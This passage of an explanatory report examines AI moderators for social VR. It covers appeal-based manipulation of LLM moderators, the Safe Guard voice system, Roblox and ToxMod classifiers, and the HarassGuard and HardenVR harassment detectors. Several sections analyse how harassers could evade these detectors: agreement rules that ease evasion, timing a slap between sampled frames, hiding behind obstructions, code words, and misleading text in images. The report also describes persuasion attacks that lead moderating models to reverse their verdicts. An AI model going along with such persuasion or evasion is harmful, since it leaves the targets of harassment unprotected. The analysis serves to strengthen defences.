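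Warnings alone have had mixed results. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) gave GPT-4o a defensive instruction while it rated how well passages answered search queries. Attacks that inserted irrelevant or hateful text then succeeded less often, but still fairly often, and the model's ratings moved further from those of human judges.

Separation would help in a different way against the boundary objections, because they introduce a new rule. A platform could accept rules only from its own policy staff and remove any that arrived with an appeal. The results on SBIC give a rough idea of the benefit. With a specific reason but no new rule, GPT-5.1 still caught 67.6% of hateful posts, compared with 56.1% under the combined objection, and Gemini 2.5 caught 81.5%, compared with 53.8% under the rule alone. For harmless posts, the benefit could be tiny, because labelling a false story as evidence doesn't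 stop it from changing the model's verdict. Gemma4-E4B's accuracy on these posts fell to 31.8% with a reason alone, almost as low as with both a reason and a new rule.

David C advises developers to assume that someone will eventually manipulate the model, and to use ordinary software to limit the damage. One approach he describes is to limit a model's permissions to those of the person whose text it is handling. An AI moderator reading a banned user's appeal could then recommend lifting the ban but not lift it, because the user can't lift it either. He also recommends logging failed attempts, because attackers usually need several tries. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

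The platform's software can also limit who reopens a verdict. It could allow one appeal per sanction, verify that a supposed reviewer's message came from staff, and stop the accused user's friends from filing further objections. These precautions are sensible and don't depend on the model's ability to resist persuasion, but no published study appears to have measured how well they work with a generative moderator.

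Closing appeals would stop rebuttal attacks but leave wrongly banned users without help. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, but even a low error rate produces many wrongful bans on a service as large as Meta's. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that the board also has "due process concerns".

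It would be better for a model that has not spoken to either party to compare their accounts in a fresh session, alongside the recording. Kim and Khashabi's results support this, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports better decisions on ambiguous content when one model argues for the prosecution, another argues for the defence, and a third decides. The failed counter-objection shows that hearing both sides is not enough if the judging model nearly always favours the accuser, so a platform would need to test that model with false accusations as well as false excuses.

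Human reviewers could decide contested cases, but language models may influence the reviewers too. The same survey describes models that summarise evidence and write justifications for reviewers at the appeal stage. If a harasser's story has persuaded the model, the summary may repeat that story as fact, so the reviewer needs to see the recording too.

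## Safe Guard: a voice moderator in VRChat

Almost all the attacks described so far were in writing, but people in social VR mostly talk. *Safe Guard*, a 2024 prototype from Northeastern University in Vancouver, used GPT-3.5 to moderate speech in VRChat. That model has long since been superseded, but the design is still worth studying because it pairs a language model that evaluates a transcript with a second detector that analyses the sound of the voice.

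### From a spoken remark to a warning

Safe Guard appears in the room as an avatar with its own VRChat account. It starts recording when sound passes a loudness threshold and stops after two seconds of silence, so it usually captures a sentence at a time. Speech-recognition software then turns the recording into text.

GPT-3.5 receives the transcript along with a definition of hate speech, four labelled examples and an instruction to answer yes or no. The researchers chose this prompt after comparing three prompts on video transcripts. When they only asked whether a text was hate speech, GPT-3.5 caught 93% of the hateful texts but also flagged 81% of the harmless ones. Adding the definition cut the false positive rate to 23% but lowered recall to 85%. Adding the examples as well brought recall back to 93%, with a false positive rate of 22%.

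The definition covers attacks on people for attributes such as race, religion, sex or disability. It excludes threats and insults unrelated to such attributes, so Safe Guard was designed to catch only some of the verbal harassment in a room.

Meanwhile, a small neural network analyses the sound of the same recording, not the words. It mainly uses measurements of how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies, and returns a score between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counted as hateful. The researchers wanted this classifier to pick up tone and emotion, and they trained it on soundtracks from a collection of 1,083 BitChute videos, about 40% of them hateful. Because the measurements also reflect music and recording quality, the classifier may have partly learned how hateful videos are produced, as well as how hostile people sound.

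Safe Guard issues a warning only if GPT-3.5 and the tone classifier both label the recording hateful. This rule is meant to avoid warning people who call a friend a rude name in a playful voice. When both labels agree that the recording is hateful, the avatar announces that it has detected hate speech. Safe Guard does not mute or ban anyone, and its designers saw it as a first step towards helping human moderators.

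Processing takes about 1.5 seconds on average. Transcription accounts for 0.95 seconds, GPT-3.5 for 0.48, and the tone analysis for less than a tenth of a second. The slowest times for each step add up to nearly four seconds. These figures exclude the two seconds of silence that end a recording, so the warning would typically come about three and a half seconds after the speaker stops, when the target has already heard everything.

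### Talking with users or watching them

In conversational mode, Safe Guard chats with a single user while checking what they say. It keeps notes on the conversation, including the user's apparent mood, and gives more weight to recent or relevant notes. In observational mode, it monitors a group without joining in, so it is harder to argue with.

Both modes use an avatar, so the software records only the audio that an account in the avatar's position would receive. Everyone can see where the avatar is, and a harasser can wait until it is out of earshot. A platform could avoid this weakness by analysing the voice feeds on its own servers, which an outside research team cannot do.

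### Five false alarms against 44 misses

To test Safe Guard, the researchers collected 204 YouTube clips of up to 20 seconds and labelled 104 of them hateful and 100 harmless. One VRChat account played the clips through its microphone while a second ran the moderator. GPT-3.5 alone had a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.06. The tone classifier alone had a recall of 0.53 and a false positive rate of 0.21. Requiring both to flag a clip gave a recall of 0.53 and a false positive rate of 0.01.

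The table converts these rates into clips. The last row did not appear in the study but follows from the others.

| Rule for flagging a clip | Hateful clips caught (of 104) | Hateful clips missed | Harmless clips flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 99 | 5 | 6 |
| Tone classifier alone | 55 | 49 | 21 |
| Both must agree | 55 | 49 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 99 | 5 | 26 |

The number of clips that at least one detector flagged is the sum of the two detectors' flags minus the clips they both flagged, which would otherwise count twice. For the hateful clips, that gives 99 + 55 − 55 = 99, a recall of 0.95. For the harmless ones, it gives 6 + 21 − 1 = 26, a false positive rate of 0.26.

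The tone classifier therefore caught no hateful clips that GPT-3.5 had missed, and could only cancel GPT-3.5's flags. It cancelled five of the six false alarms, but also 44 of the 99 correct flags, so GPT-3.5 would have done much better on these clips alone. The study's precision figure of 0.96 would fit two remaining false alarms better than one, but this hardly affects the comparison.

The trade looks more reasonable where hate speech is rare. Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, analysed 207 million observations from the shooting game Call of Duty, each covering one player in one match. A commercial voice moderator, ToxMod, had flagged about 0.04% of them. If the same share of recordings, 400 in every million, were hateful, GPT-3.5 alone would catch 380 of them and wrongly flag about 60,000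 others. Requiring agreement would reduce the catches to 212 and the false alarms to about 10,000, avoiding roughly 300 false alarms for each additional miss.

This calculation is rough, since ToxMod doesn't catch all abuse and a match contains many recordings. But it explains why a platform might accept a moderator that misses nearly half of what it should catch. It also shows that neither version of Safe Guard could safely punish people by itself, because about 98% of the flags would be wrong even when both detectors agree.

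### What an evader has to get past

Requiring both detectors to flag a remark makes evasion easier, because a harasser has to get past only one of them, rather than both as when a flag from either is enough. It also means that recall can be no higher than that of the weaker detector.

Suppose a disguised remark has probability a of passing the first detector and, independently, probability b of passing the second. If both detectors must flag the remark to catch it, it passes with probability a + b − ab. If one flag is enough, it passes with probability ab. When a and b are both 30%, these probabilities are 51% and 9%.

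Safe Guard's rule requires both detectors to flag speech, so it can miss hateful words in a calm voice or harmless words in a menacing one. If either detector were enough, a harasser would need both mild words and a mild voice to avoid being flagged, which leaves much less room for abuse. In practice, the two detectors' errors are not independent. Background noise and laughter made errors more likely in both, and a code word in a friendly voice might also pass both.

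A platform could also act automatically when the detectors agree and have a person review the remarks that only GPT-3.5 flagged. In the test, that person would have reviewed 49 clips, 44 of them hateful. In a million recordings with 400 hateful ones, however, the person would have to review about 50,000 harmless recordings to find 168 hateful ones.

Rec Room, which has since closed, muted or banned a user only after several flags over time. The company reasoned that if 5% of its flags were wrong, ten flags against the same person left almost no doubt, since the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. This holds only if the errors are independent. If someone's accent or faulty microphone causes one wrong flag, it will probably cause the next one too.

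Waiting for repeated flags also helps a harasser who evades detection most of the time. Suppose a platform acts after three flags and someone makes ten abusive remarks. If the moderator has a 53% chance of catching each remark, the platform will act in about 96% of cases. If evasion lowers that chance to 10%, it will act in only 7%. Rec Room admitted that it sometimes missed speech it should have caught, and said it would work on this next.

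### Voice moderation in games since 2024

Games companies have since gone much further than Safe Guard. Roblox, whose 2024 system Safe Guard's designers took as a starting point, scores sound recordings directly with a classifier, not a generative moderator. Its *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that the company began with almost no labelled recordings and considered both the words and how people said them.

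Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier's recall on English voice chat rose from 30.9% in the first public version to 59.1% in the second. The third version, released in June 2026, reaches 67.9% in English. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports 61% recall across all 30 supported languages, weighted by their use on the platform. Safe Guard's two detectors together caught 53% at the same false positive rate. Their test material was also easier, since half the YouTube clips were hateful and only one person was playing them.

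Roblox's recordings came from real users, some of whom may have been trying to evade moderation, but the published figures do not separate these cases. The company has also made the classifier free to download, which helps smaller platforms but lets harassers practise evading it without querying Roblox, whereas the HateBench attackers had to build their own copy.

Modulate's ToxMod has moderated voice chat in Call of Duty since 2023. According to *Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), it first monitors conversations for early signs of trouble, such as shouting or crying, and closely analyses only those that show them. It then passes likely violations to staff at Activision, the game's publisher. Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, gives privacy as one reason for this staged design. Cost is presumably another, as he says that a company can process millions of words or word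 fragments of text for the price of processing one hour of audio.

Stages save money and reduce false alarms, but the rule about agreement applies to them too, because a remark that the first stage does not flag never reaches the second. A harasser who speaks calmly may therefore avoid close analysis. ToxMod partly compensates by using signs that the harasser does not control, such as another player becoming unusually quiet. Activision can also leave some players unmonitored. Morrier and colleagues designed an algorithm that chooses whom to monitor based on facts such as recent reports against a player and whether the player is with friends.

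By November 2025, ToxMod covered English, Spanish, Portuguese, French and German, with Italian to follow. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports more than 8.3 million penalties since the release of Black Ops 6 a year earlier, but gives no recall or false positive rate. The total also includes penalties for typed chat and usernames.

Companies prefer to report how much abuse has fallen. After ToxMod's wider release, the number of Call of Duty players exposed to severe voice abuse dropped by about half, and Rec Room reported a fall of around 70% in toxic voice chat. But if a company counts abuse with its own detector, the count will fall both when people behave better and when they get better at hiding abuse. Roblox has somewhat better evidence because it uses reports from users, who can report abuse that its classifier misses. In the US, abuse reports per hour of speech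 fell by more than 50% after Roblox introduced the first version of the classifier and began notifying users.

At least one active VR game, Gorilla Tag, uses automated voice moderation. Voice is almost the only way its players can communicate, and GGWP's software monitors their speech alongside paid human moderators. Android Central's *Gorilla Tag finally fixed its voice moderation problem* notes that players sometimes pressure children into saying offensive things they don't understand. The child then risks being penalized, and a moderator that judges each voice separately has no evidence against the player who applied the pressure.

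### When the transcript is wrong

Unlike typed text, speech may reach the moderator as something the speaker never said, and a few such errors can do a lot of damage.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) measured this with 100 harmless artificial conversations. They made 24,000 variants, replacing one turn in each with something unsafe, such as harassment or a threat, at one of five levels of severity. Each model gave every conversation a safety score from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated how far the average score dropped from that of the harmless originals at each level of severity, and called the smallest of the five drops the model's sensitivity.

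Llama 3.1, a text-only language model, had a sensitivity of 0.457 with perfect transcripts, but only 0.28 to 0.29 with transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program. Yet the larger version of Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong, and the smaller version about 5%. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a verdict often depends on a few words, so an almost perfect transcript can still lack the evidence. This would also explain why the more accurate version of Whisper did not help.

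Speech recognition seems especially likely to mistranscribe slurs. Oshima, Hosoda and Iiguni (2026), in *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models*, had a speech synthesiser pronounce hateful sentences, then tried to mask the hateful words in the transcripts. A standard combination of Whisper and a BERT text classifier masked only 36.7% of them. In one example, the software transcribed a slur as a similar-sounding everyday word, so the classifier could not detect it. Fine-tuning the speech recogniser on hate speech raised the share to 54.4%. Connecting the recogniser's internal representation of the sound directly to a language model, and training both, raised it to 58.6%. The synthetic speech had no background noise, so masking slurs would probably be harder in a real room.

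However, better transcripts do not always help much. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) found mistakes in 21% of the automatic transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish recordings. Correcting them improved the text classifiers only slightly, and barely changed how often the classifiers wrongly flagged recordings that mentioned a social group. Most of those false flags came from the classifiers themselves. To measure how much transcription errors affect moderation, a platform has to test its own recogniser and moderator together.

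Speech recognition is also less accurate for some accents, so some users will get away with more abuse than others, and some will face more false alarms. Detection varies even more between languages. At a false positive rate of 1%, Roblox lists a recall of 75.2% for Polish and 29.5% for Czech. Two people who share a language that the moderator handles badly can abuse each other in it with little risk and without disguising what they say.

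Moderators that work from audio instead of a transcript may help here. In *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages*, Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) trained a simple classifier on a general model's representations of speech in ten Indian languages. It came within one to three points of a system trained fully for the task.

Noise and interruptions cause further errors. When Safe Guard's designers reviewed its mistakes, they found poor recordings, music, singing and speakers who laughed as they talked. They had not tested what happens when several people speak at once, because a single account played every clip. In a crowded room, the recogniser may merge two people's sentences or drop one of them, and a recording may not end because it needs two seconds of silence to stop. A harasser's friends could make this noise on purpose. A platform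 can reduce these errors by processing each user's microphone feed separately and filtering out stretches without speech, as Roblox does.

Researchers have also designed sounds to mislead speech recognisers and audio models. Systems such as *AudioGuard* (2026) are meant to protect against a range of audio threats.

### When the words are harmless

Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone of voice. A model that takes audio as well as text should be able to use tone, but the general-purpose models that researchers have tested are not very good at it.

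Ivry and Watanabe compared Llama with three models of similar size that accept audio. Even with their best inputs, the three models reached sensitivities of only 0.23 to 0.28, about the same as Llama with Whisper's transcripts and well below Llama with perfect transcripts. Adding sound to a transcript improved some results and worsened others.

Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied speech that is harmful only in its delivery. They assembled 32,561 clips, of which 6,728 had harmless words but a toxic manner, such as a sarcastic, frightening or sexual tone. They asked models whether the harm came from the words, the delivery or both. Gemini-2.5-Flash had an F1 score of 0.20 for recognising harm in the delivery, and GPT-4o Audio scored close to zero. ToxiAlert, a classifier they trained on the same collection, scored 0.83.

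ToxiAlert had the advantage of being the only one of the three trained on these clips. More than a third of them were characters voiced by a speech synthesiser, so ToxiAlert may have learned patterns specific to synthetic speech as well as patterns in human speech. On a separate collection, labelled only by the words spoken, it caught 81% of the toxic clips and GPT-4o Audio caught 49%. But the published scores imply that ToxiAlert also wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless clips in that collection, compared with 10% for GPT-4o Audio. Both general models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

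Sarcasm is difficult because the voice can reverse the meaning of a compliment. People can often recognise it from the voice alone, but models tend to follow the words when voice and words conflict, according to research on emotion cited in *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026). There is also no single sarcastic tone for a model to learn. Two studies of Cantonese speakers disagreed on whether sarcasm raises or lowers pitch. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) found that adding sound helped a model detect some sarcasm it had missed in the text, but also led it to find sarcasm where there was none.

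Sound can also help protect innocent speakers. Bell and colleagues compared a classifier that used both recordings and transcripts with a version that had only transcripts when it made its decisions. The version with sound flagged none of the remarks that people could not decide were toxic or not, while the text-only version flagged some. But the version with sound also had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers in the study.

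Code words are hard to detect for a different reason, because neither the words nor the voice has to sound hostile. Olaizola Rosenblat gives a hypothetical example, not a test result, of how ToxMod might detect a recruiter by considering coded conspiracy theories together with signs such as flattery of a child and an invitation to a private server.

### Written disguises spoken aloud

Dots between letters, look-alike symbols, missing spaces and split characters disappear when someone says the word, and a phonetic respelling sounds like the original. A moderator that works from speech therefore doesn't need the spelling correction that text filters need.

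A speaker can still distort a word, but the target has to understand it on first hearing. The recogniser may transcribe the original word, replace it with another or drop it, and a speaker who cannot see the transcript won't know which. No published study appears to have measured how often such distortions get past a voice moderator while people still understand them.

Disguises that change the wording still work in speech. A paraphrase, an insinuation or a code word is as easy to say as to type, and friends can agree on a code word in advance. Surrounding an insult with friendly talk also works in speech, at least in principle. Pausing partway through an insult may work like spreading it over several text messages, because software that splits speech at pauses may classify each part separately.

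A speaker can even use milder words than a writer could, because tone of voice conveys some of the hostility. The woman in the corner can tell from how the man says "you look nice today" that it is a threat, but a transcript would record only the words of a compliment.

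## HarassGuard: detecting physical harassment from video

HarassGuard is a prototype that tries to detect physical harassment from video, such as the man in the corner repeatedly reaching for the woman's body. South Korean researchers built it around GPT-4o and presented it at the IEEE VR conference in 2026.

### Staged harassment with a single avatar

The researchers knew of no collection of harassment videos from social VR, so they made their own. They built a small virtual world and asked 14 people, in groups of two to four, to take turns as attacker and victim. Attackers punched, slapped or hit other avatars with objects, pushed their faces up close (looming), followed them around or blocked their way. Everyone used the same human-shaped avatar. For harmless footage, participants chatted, played rock-paper-scissors and tried out several games.

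In one game, players hit pigs with a hammer. Swinging at a pig is normal play, but the same swing at another player is harassment, so a model that recognises only the movement will confuse the two. Avatars also don't recoil when hit, so the model lacks a sign it could use in footage of a real fight. The researchers chose a vision-language model partly because they could describe such things in words instead of collecting thousands of examples.

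After discarding unusable footage, the HarassGuard researchers had 825 recordings of 12 people, which they cut into 3,408 ten-second clips. About 76% of the clips showed harassment.

This collection may make the task too easy. The researchers used one room, which had a climbing wall, only for harmless play, and about a fifth of the harmless clips came from it. A model trained on these clips could classify them correctly by recognising the wall. The study also doesn't describe keeping all of a person's clips in either the training set or the test set, so the same people, and even the same recordings, may appear in both.

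### Six frames and a list of questions

Software takes six frames from each clip. The basic prompt tells GPT-4o to judge only what avatars do to each other, and describes harassment as clearly hostile action, such as punching, slapping or following very closely. A longer prompt adds definitions of each kind of harassment and a rule that several weak signs together, such as following and blocking, count as harassment. The step-by-step prompt also has the model work through a list of questions before it answers, including whether the avatars are interacting and whether one is hitting another. GPT-4o returns a label and a short reason.

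These definitions don't distinguish friends from strangers. The harmless clips apparently contained no play-fighting, so the study doesn't measure how often HarassGuard would flag friends who slap each other for fun.

Following is also hard to identify from such short clips. The researchers define it as tracking someone repeatedly over time, but the model classifies each ten-second clip separately. If a man trailed a woman for five minutes, the footage would be split into 30 clips, many of which might show only two people walking.

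HarassGuard takes about 5.5 seconds to process a clip. If it waits for each clip to end, an alert would come between 5.5 and 15.5 seconds after a slap, depending on when in the clip the slap happened. That is too late to prevent the slap but early enough to interrupt a longer attack.

### Accuracy when most clips show harassment

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 200 of the clips. With the step-by-step prompt, the fine-tuned model distinguished harassment from harmless conduct with 88.09% accuracy. That is only 12 percentage points better than the 76% a moderator would have scored by always answering "harassment". One of the older models tested for comparison scored 77% by almost always giving that answer.

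Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81.5% to 88.1%, but average recall slipped from 0.839 to 0.826. Average recall here is the mean of two shares, the harassing clips that the model caught and the harmless clips that it correctly passed. HarassGuard doesn't report the two shares separately, but they follow from the published figures. If h is the share of harassing clips caught and b the share of harmless clips passed, then

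accuracy = 0.76h + 0.24b, and average recall = (h + b) / 2.

For the fine-tuned model, h + b is 1.652. Substituting this into the first equation gives 0.881 = 0.52h + 0.396, so h is about 0.93 and b about 0.72. The author of this report calculated the last two columns of the table in this way, assuming that the test clips had the same mix as the whole collection. The calculated shares reproduce the study's precision figures almost exactly.

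| Version | Accuracy | Average recall | Harassing clips caught | Harmless clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 66.8% | 0.758 | 59% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 81.5% | 0.839 | 79% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 88.1% | 0.826 | 93% | 28% |
| Video classifier without a language model | 88.0% | 0.834 | 92% | 25% |

Fine-tuning therefore made the model much more likely to answer "harassment". It caught more of the harassing clips but also wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. This is probably because the 200 training clips had the same mix of harassing and harmless clips as the rest, so "harassment" was the right answer for about three in four of them.

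Harassment is much rarer in a real room. If 100 of 10,000 clips showed harassment, the model without fine-tuning would catch 79 and wrongly flag about 1,130 harmless clips, for an accuracy of 89%. The fine-tuned model would catch 93 but wrongly flag about 2,760, for an accuracy of 72%. The fine-tuned model is more accurate only if harassment makes up more than about 54% of clips. A platform could probably reduce this problem by fine-tuning on a more realistic mix of clips, but the researchers didn't try that.

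The video classifier in the last row needed 1,115 training clips to match what GPT-4o achieved with 200. This is the best argument for using a vision-language model here, since a platform would need to stage or label far fewer examples to cover a new kind of conduct. However, the classifier was faster, taking about 3.2 seconds per clip.

### Telling one kind of harassment from another

The researchers also asked the models to sort clips into four classes: aggressive behaviour (punching, slapping and hitting with objects), personal space violation (looming and following), disruptive behaviour (blocking) and harmless conduct. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did best when the prompt included a few labelled examples, with 68.85% accuracy. That is well above the 41% it would have scored by always answering "aggressive behaviour", but slightly below the video classifier's 70.6%.

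Average recall across the four classes was only 57%, which means the model did much worse on some classes than on others. The study doesn't report which ones. Blocking made up 9% of the clips, so a model could miss most of them without losing much accuracy.

A live alert may only need to detect that something is wrong. The kind of harassment matters more when a platform chooses a penalty or explains a ban. If a model misclassifies the harassment in nearly a third of cases, the platform would give many people the wrong reason for their ban.

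Examples in the prompt had the opposite effect on the simpler task of deciding whether a clip showed harassment. They cut the accuracy of the model without fine-tuning to 32%. By the same calculation as before, it caught only about 11% of the harassing clips and wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless ones. A platform should therefore test every change to its prompt, even one that usually helps.

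### Choosing "benign" when uncertain

HarassGuard's instruction to answer "benign" when uncertain is sensible where harassment is rare. Suppose the model is uncertain about 100 clips, five of which show harassment. Labeling them all benign produces five misses, while labeling them all harassment produces 95 false alarms.

As in EvoHarmBench, such leniency also helps evaders, who here only have to make their conduct ambiguous. A hand held briefly near another avatar's body could be a greeting, and a user who stands too close could be trying to hear. The rule about weak signs partly offsets this, but only if a clip contains two or more of them.

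The researchers didn't test the prompt without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. Fine-tuning evidently outweighed it to some extent, since the fine-tuned model wrongly flagged 28% of harmless clips even with the instruction in the prompt. A platform that adds such an instruction can't assume it will protect innocent users from being flagged.

### The chance of photographing a slap

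Six evenly spaced frames in ten seconds are about 1.7 seconds apart. The probabilities that follow are the author's own calculations. If frames are s seconds apart, an action that starts at a random moment and lasts d seconds has a d/s chance of appearing in at least one frame, or 100% if d is longer than s. A half-second slap therefore has a 0.5/1.67, or 30%, chance of appearing in a frame. Someone who looms over another avatar for three seconds will always appear in at least one.

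Repetition quickly makes detection more likely. If the slaps come at unrelated moments, the chance that at least one of n slaps appears in a frame is 1 − 0.7^n, or 51% for two slaps, 66% for three and 83% for five. The outcome is less predictable when the slaps come in a steady rhythm, because if the rhythm matches the spacing of the frames, either every slap appears in a frame or none does.

A harasser who slaps once and leaves thus has a good chance that no frame will show the slap, even if he doesn't know when the software takes its frames. If he did know, he could time the slap to improve his odds, but a platform can prevent this by taking one frame at a random moment in each sixth of the clip. The chance of catching a single slap would stay between 28% and 30%.

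HarassGuard may still detect harassment when it misses the slap itself, since other frames may show the harasser closing in or raising an arm. But a frame that shows the slap may not be enough, because a still image of a hand against a face could also show a friendly touch. HarassGuard caught far more than 30% of harassing clips, probably because people acting out harassment for an experiment do it repeatedly and in plain view.

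Sampling two frames per second would catch every half-second slap, but the model would have to process 20 images per clip instead of six.

### Whether more frames would be enough

Frame sampling is a known weakness of video moderators. *UNIVID* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for moderating videos, acknowledges that a violation in a single frame may escape detection if the software doesn't select that frame.

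A platform can also choose frames by their content instead of spacing them evenly. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a video wherever its content changes, then takes from each part one typical frame and one that differs sharply from those around it. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 8,000 videos into which they had inserted unrelated images for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. At one frame every two seconds, even spacing caught about 12% of the insertions, a little above the 5 to 10% that the formula for slaps would give. Their method caught 84.7%. TikTok uses the method in video moderation, and Zhao and colleagues report that it raised recall for brief harmful content there, though they give no figure.

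The gain would probably be smaller in social VR, because a slap is one quick movement among many and stands out less than an inserted picture. On real footage of crime and violence, with one frame every ten seconds, the method caught 63.8% of events, compared with 60.6% for evenly spaced frames. Zhao and colleagues also warn that catching more brief content can increase false positives.

Even with the right frames, models often fail to understand brief events. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions about actions in videos. Most of the actions lasted a second or less. People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. On the full set, the best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4% with one frame per second. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 26.9% to 38.3% when given five frames per second instead of one, but did no better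 with 16.

Liu and colleagues then had people check whether the frames contained enough evidence to answer the questions. At eight frames per second, the evidence was sufficient for more than 90% of the 300 questions checked, yet the open-weight models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. Many of the errors therefore came from how the models interpreted the frames.

These percentages don't measure how often a moderator would miss a slap, because many of the questions ask for a count or a detailed description, and a multiple-choice answer counts as correct only if the model chooses it in every tested order of the options. Stronger models have also come out since June 2026. Still, a platform that pays for more frames should measure whether its model uses them.

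### Other avatars, hidden views and crowds

HarassGuard used a single avatar to study behaviour without differences in appearance. Social VR users can appear as cartoon figures, animals or objects, and a slap from an avatar without hands may look unlike those in the training clips. The paper suggests further fine-tuning on small sets of other avatars, or reducing every avatar to a skeleton of joints before the model classifies the video. A skeleton would help with different clothes and faces, but it is less clear what it would show for an avatar without a human shape.

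Obstructions affected the recordings of six of the 14 participants, even though nobody was trying to hide. This happened despite four virtual cameras that followed the participants and a fifth that recorded what they saw. Walls, tables and other objects blocked most of the view in two participants' recordings, which the researchers discarded. The recordings of the other four were partly obstructed, so the researchers kept only the clear stretches. The 88% accuracy therefore applies to footage with a clear view, and accuracy could be much lower if a harasser stays behind furniture.

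A platform's software has the position of every wall and avatar, so it could place a virtual camera wherever the view is clear or render the scene without furniture. HarassGuard is designed for video from a camera for each user or from a bystander's recording, and the study doesn't test either arrangement in a busy room.

The researchers also removed all clips with more than two people, because the models they tested misidentified avatars in those clips. Public rooms in social VR often hold many more people. In a crowd, the model has to work out who touched whom, other avatars may block the view, and several harassers can each do something too minor to flag by itself.

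Finally, the attackers in the study had no reason to evade the moderator. The researchers asked them to perform one kind of harassment at a time according to written definitions, and told them how to hold the controllers for a punch and for a slap. The resulting clips suit a first test of whether a model can recognise these acts, but a harasser would choose acts that are hard for a moderator to recognise.

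### HardenVR: judging movement and button presses

A moderator can avoid some of these problems by using the data that moves the avatars instead of pictures of them. For *HardenVR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 people in groups of two to four on a modified version of Mozilla Hubs, a social VR platform. The participants pinched, punched, pushed, slapped and grabbed one another, and waved, hugged and shook hands. At each moment, the software stored the position of each avatar and its hands, and which controller buttons the participant was touching or pressing.

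HardenVR's model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but it does not process or produce text and so is not a generative moderator. It classifies short stretches of movement using people's positions relative to each other. Position matters because the same arm movement can be a handshake if it ends at someone's hand or a slap if it ends at their face.

HardenVR reached 98.26% accuracy, with similar precision and recall. Its data contained about five ordinary interactions for every act of harassment, a more realistic mix than HarassGuard's. With that mix, a classifier that always answered "harmless" would have scored about 83%. Three existing models for recognising human activity scored between 62% and 83% on the same data.

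Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers left out the button data. They tested every combination of the three kinds of data, and all four combinations with buttons did better than the three without. The buttons were so informative in this experiment partly because the controllers use them to set the shape of the avatar's hand, and the researchers had listed which buttons each gesture requires. A punch, for example, involved every button on the list, so the model could recognise it largely from the grip participants needed to make a fist.

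If a user strikes someone without making the expected hand shape, such a model would have much less evidence of the strike, although the target would still see an avatar hitting them. Some headsets also track bare hands, which leaves no button presses to record. HardenVR leaves this to future work.

On the other hand, the platform already knows where a user's hands are, so a table can't hide them, and changing an avatar's costume doesn't alter that data. HardenVR also deals with groups by sorting people by how close together they are, then analysing those who are near each other. But its model was too slow for live use on the researchers' hardware, taking about four seconds to process three seconds of data.

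Movement data would also be useful alongside video. The software could take extra frames when a hand moves suddenly towards another avatar, which would make it much less likely to miss a half-second slap. However, if the platform acted only when both detectors flagged harassment, evasion would become easier, as it did with Safe Guard.

Utrecht University's *Moderating Social XR* is another project on non-verbal harassment, including gestures and invasions of personal space. Its models are meant to flag possible cases for human moderators to review, which is a more realistic role for detectors with error rates like HarassGuard's.

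### The privacy cost of motion data

HarassGuard avoids motion data mainly for privacy reasons. People's head and hand movements are distinctive enough to identify them, and people can't change these movements the way they can change a password. The paper cites a 2023 study in which Nair and colleagues identified more than 50,000 VR users from such movements. Someone who obtained HardenVR-style records from two platforms might be able to link a person's accounts even if the names were different.

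Removing names therefore gives limited protection. HardenVR deleted usernames and personal details from its data and restricted who may use it, and the restriction is probably more important.

Platforms already need head and hand positions to animate avatars, so they may not need to collect more data for a moderator. The added risk comes from keeping the data, combining it with button presses and passing it to other companies. A platform could reduce this risk by analysing the data as it arrives and deleting it within seconds unless the moderator flags something, although it would then have less evidence for an appeal.

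HarassGuard's six still frames reveal much less about how a person moves than a continuous record does, which is an advantage for privacy. Frames can also serve as evidence that the accused and the target can understand, whereas a table of hand coordinates means little to most people. But cameras that follow every user also record who met whom and what they did together, which many people would consider private. HarassGuard sent its frames to an outside company's model through public web addresses. The researchers had anonymised the frames and their participants had consented, but a platform with real users would need a safer method.

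More frames, more cameras and a record of movement would all make harassment harder to hide, but each would also give the platform more information about everyone else in the room.

### Misleading text in the picture

Social VR users can customise their avatars and, on some platforms, build the worlds, so they control part of the image that a vision-language moderator receives. Researchers have found that text in an image can mislead such models, because they treat the words as evidence of what the image shows.

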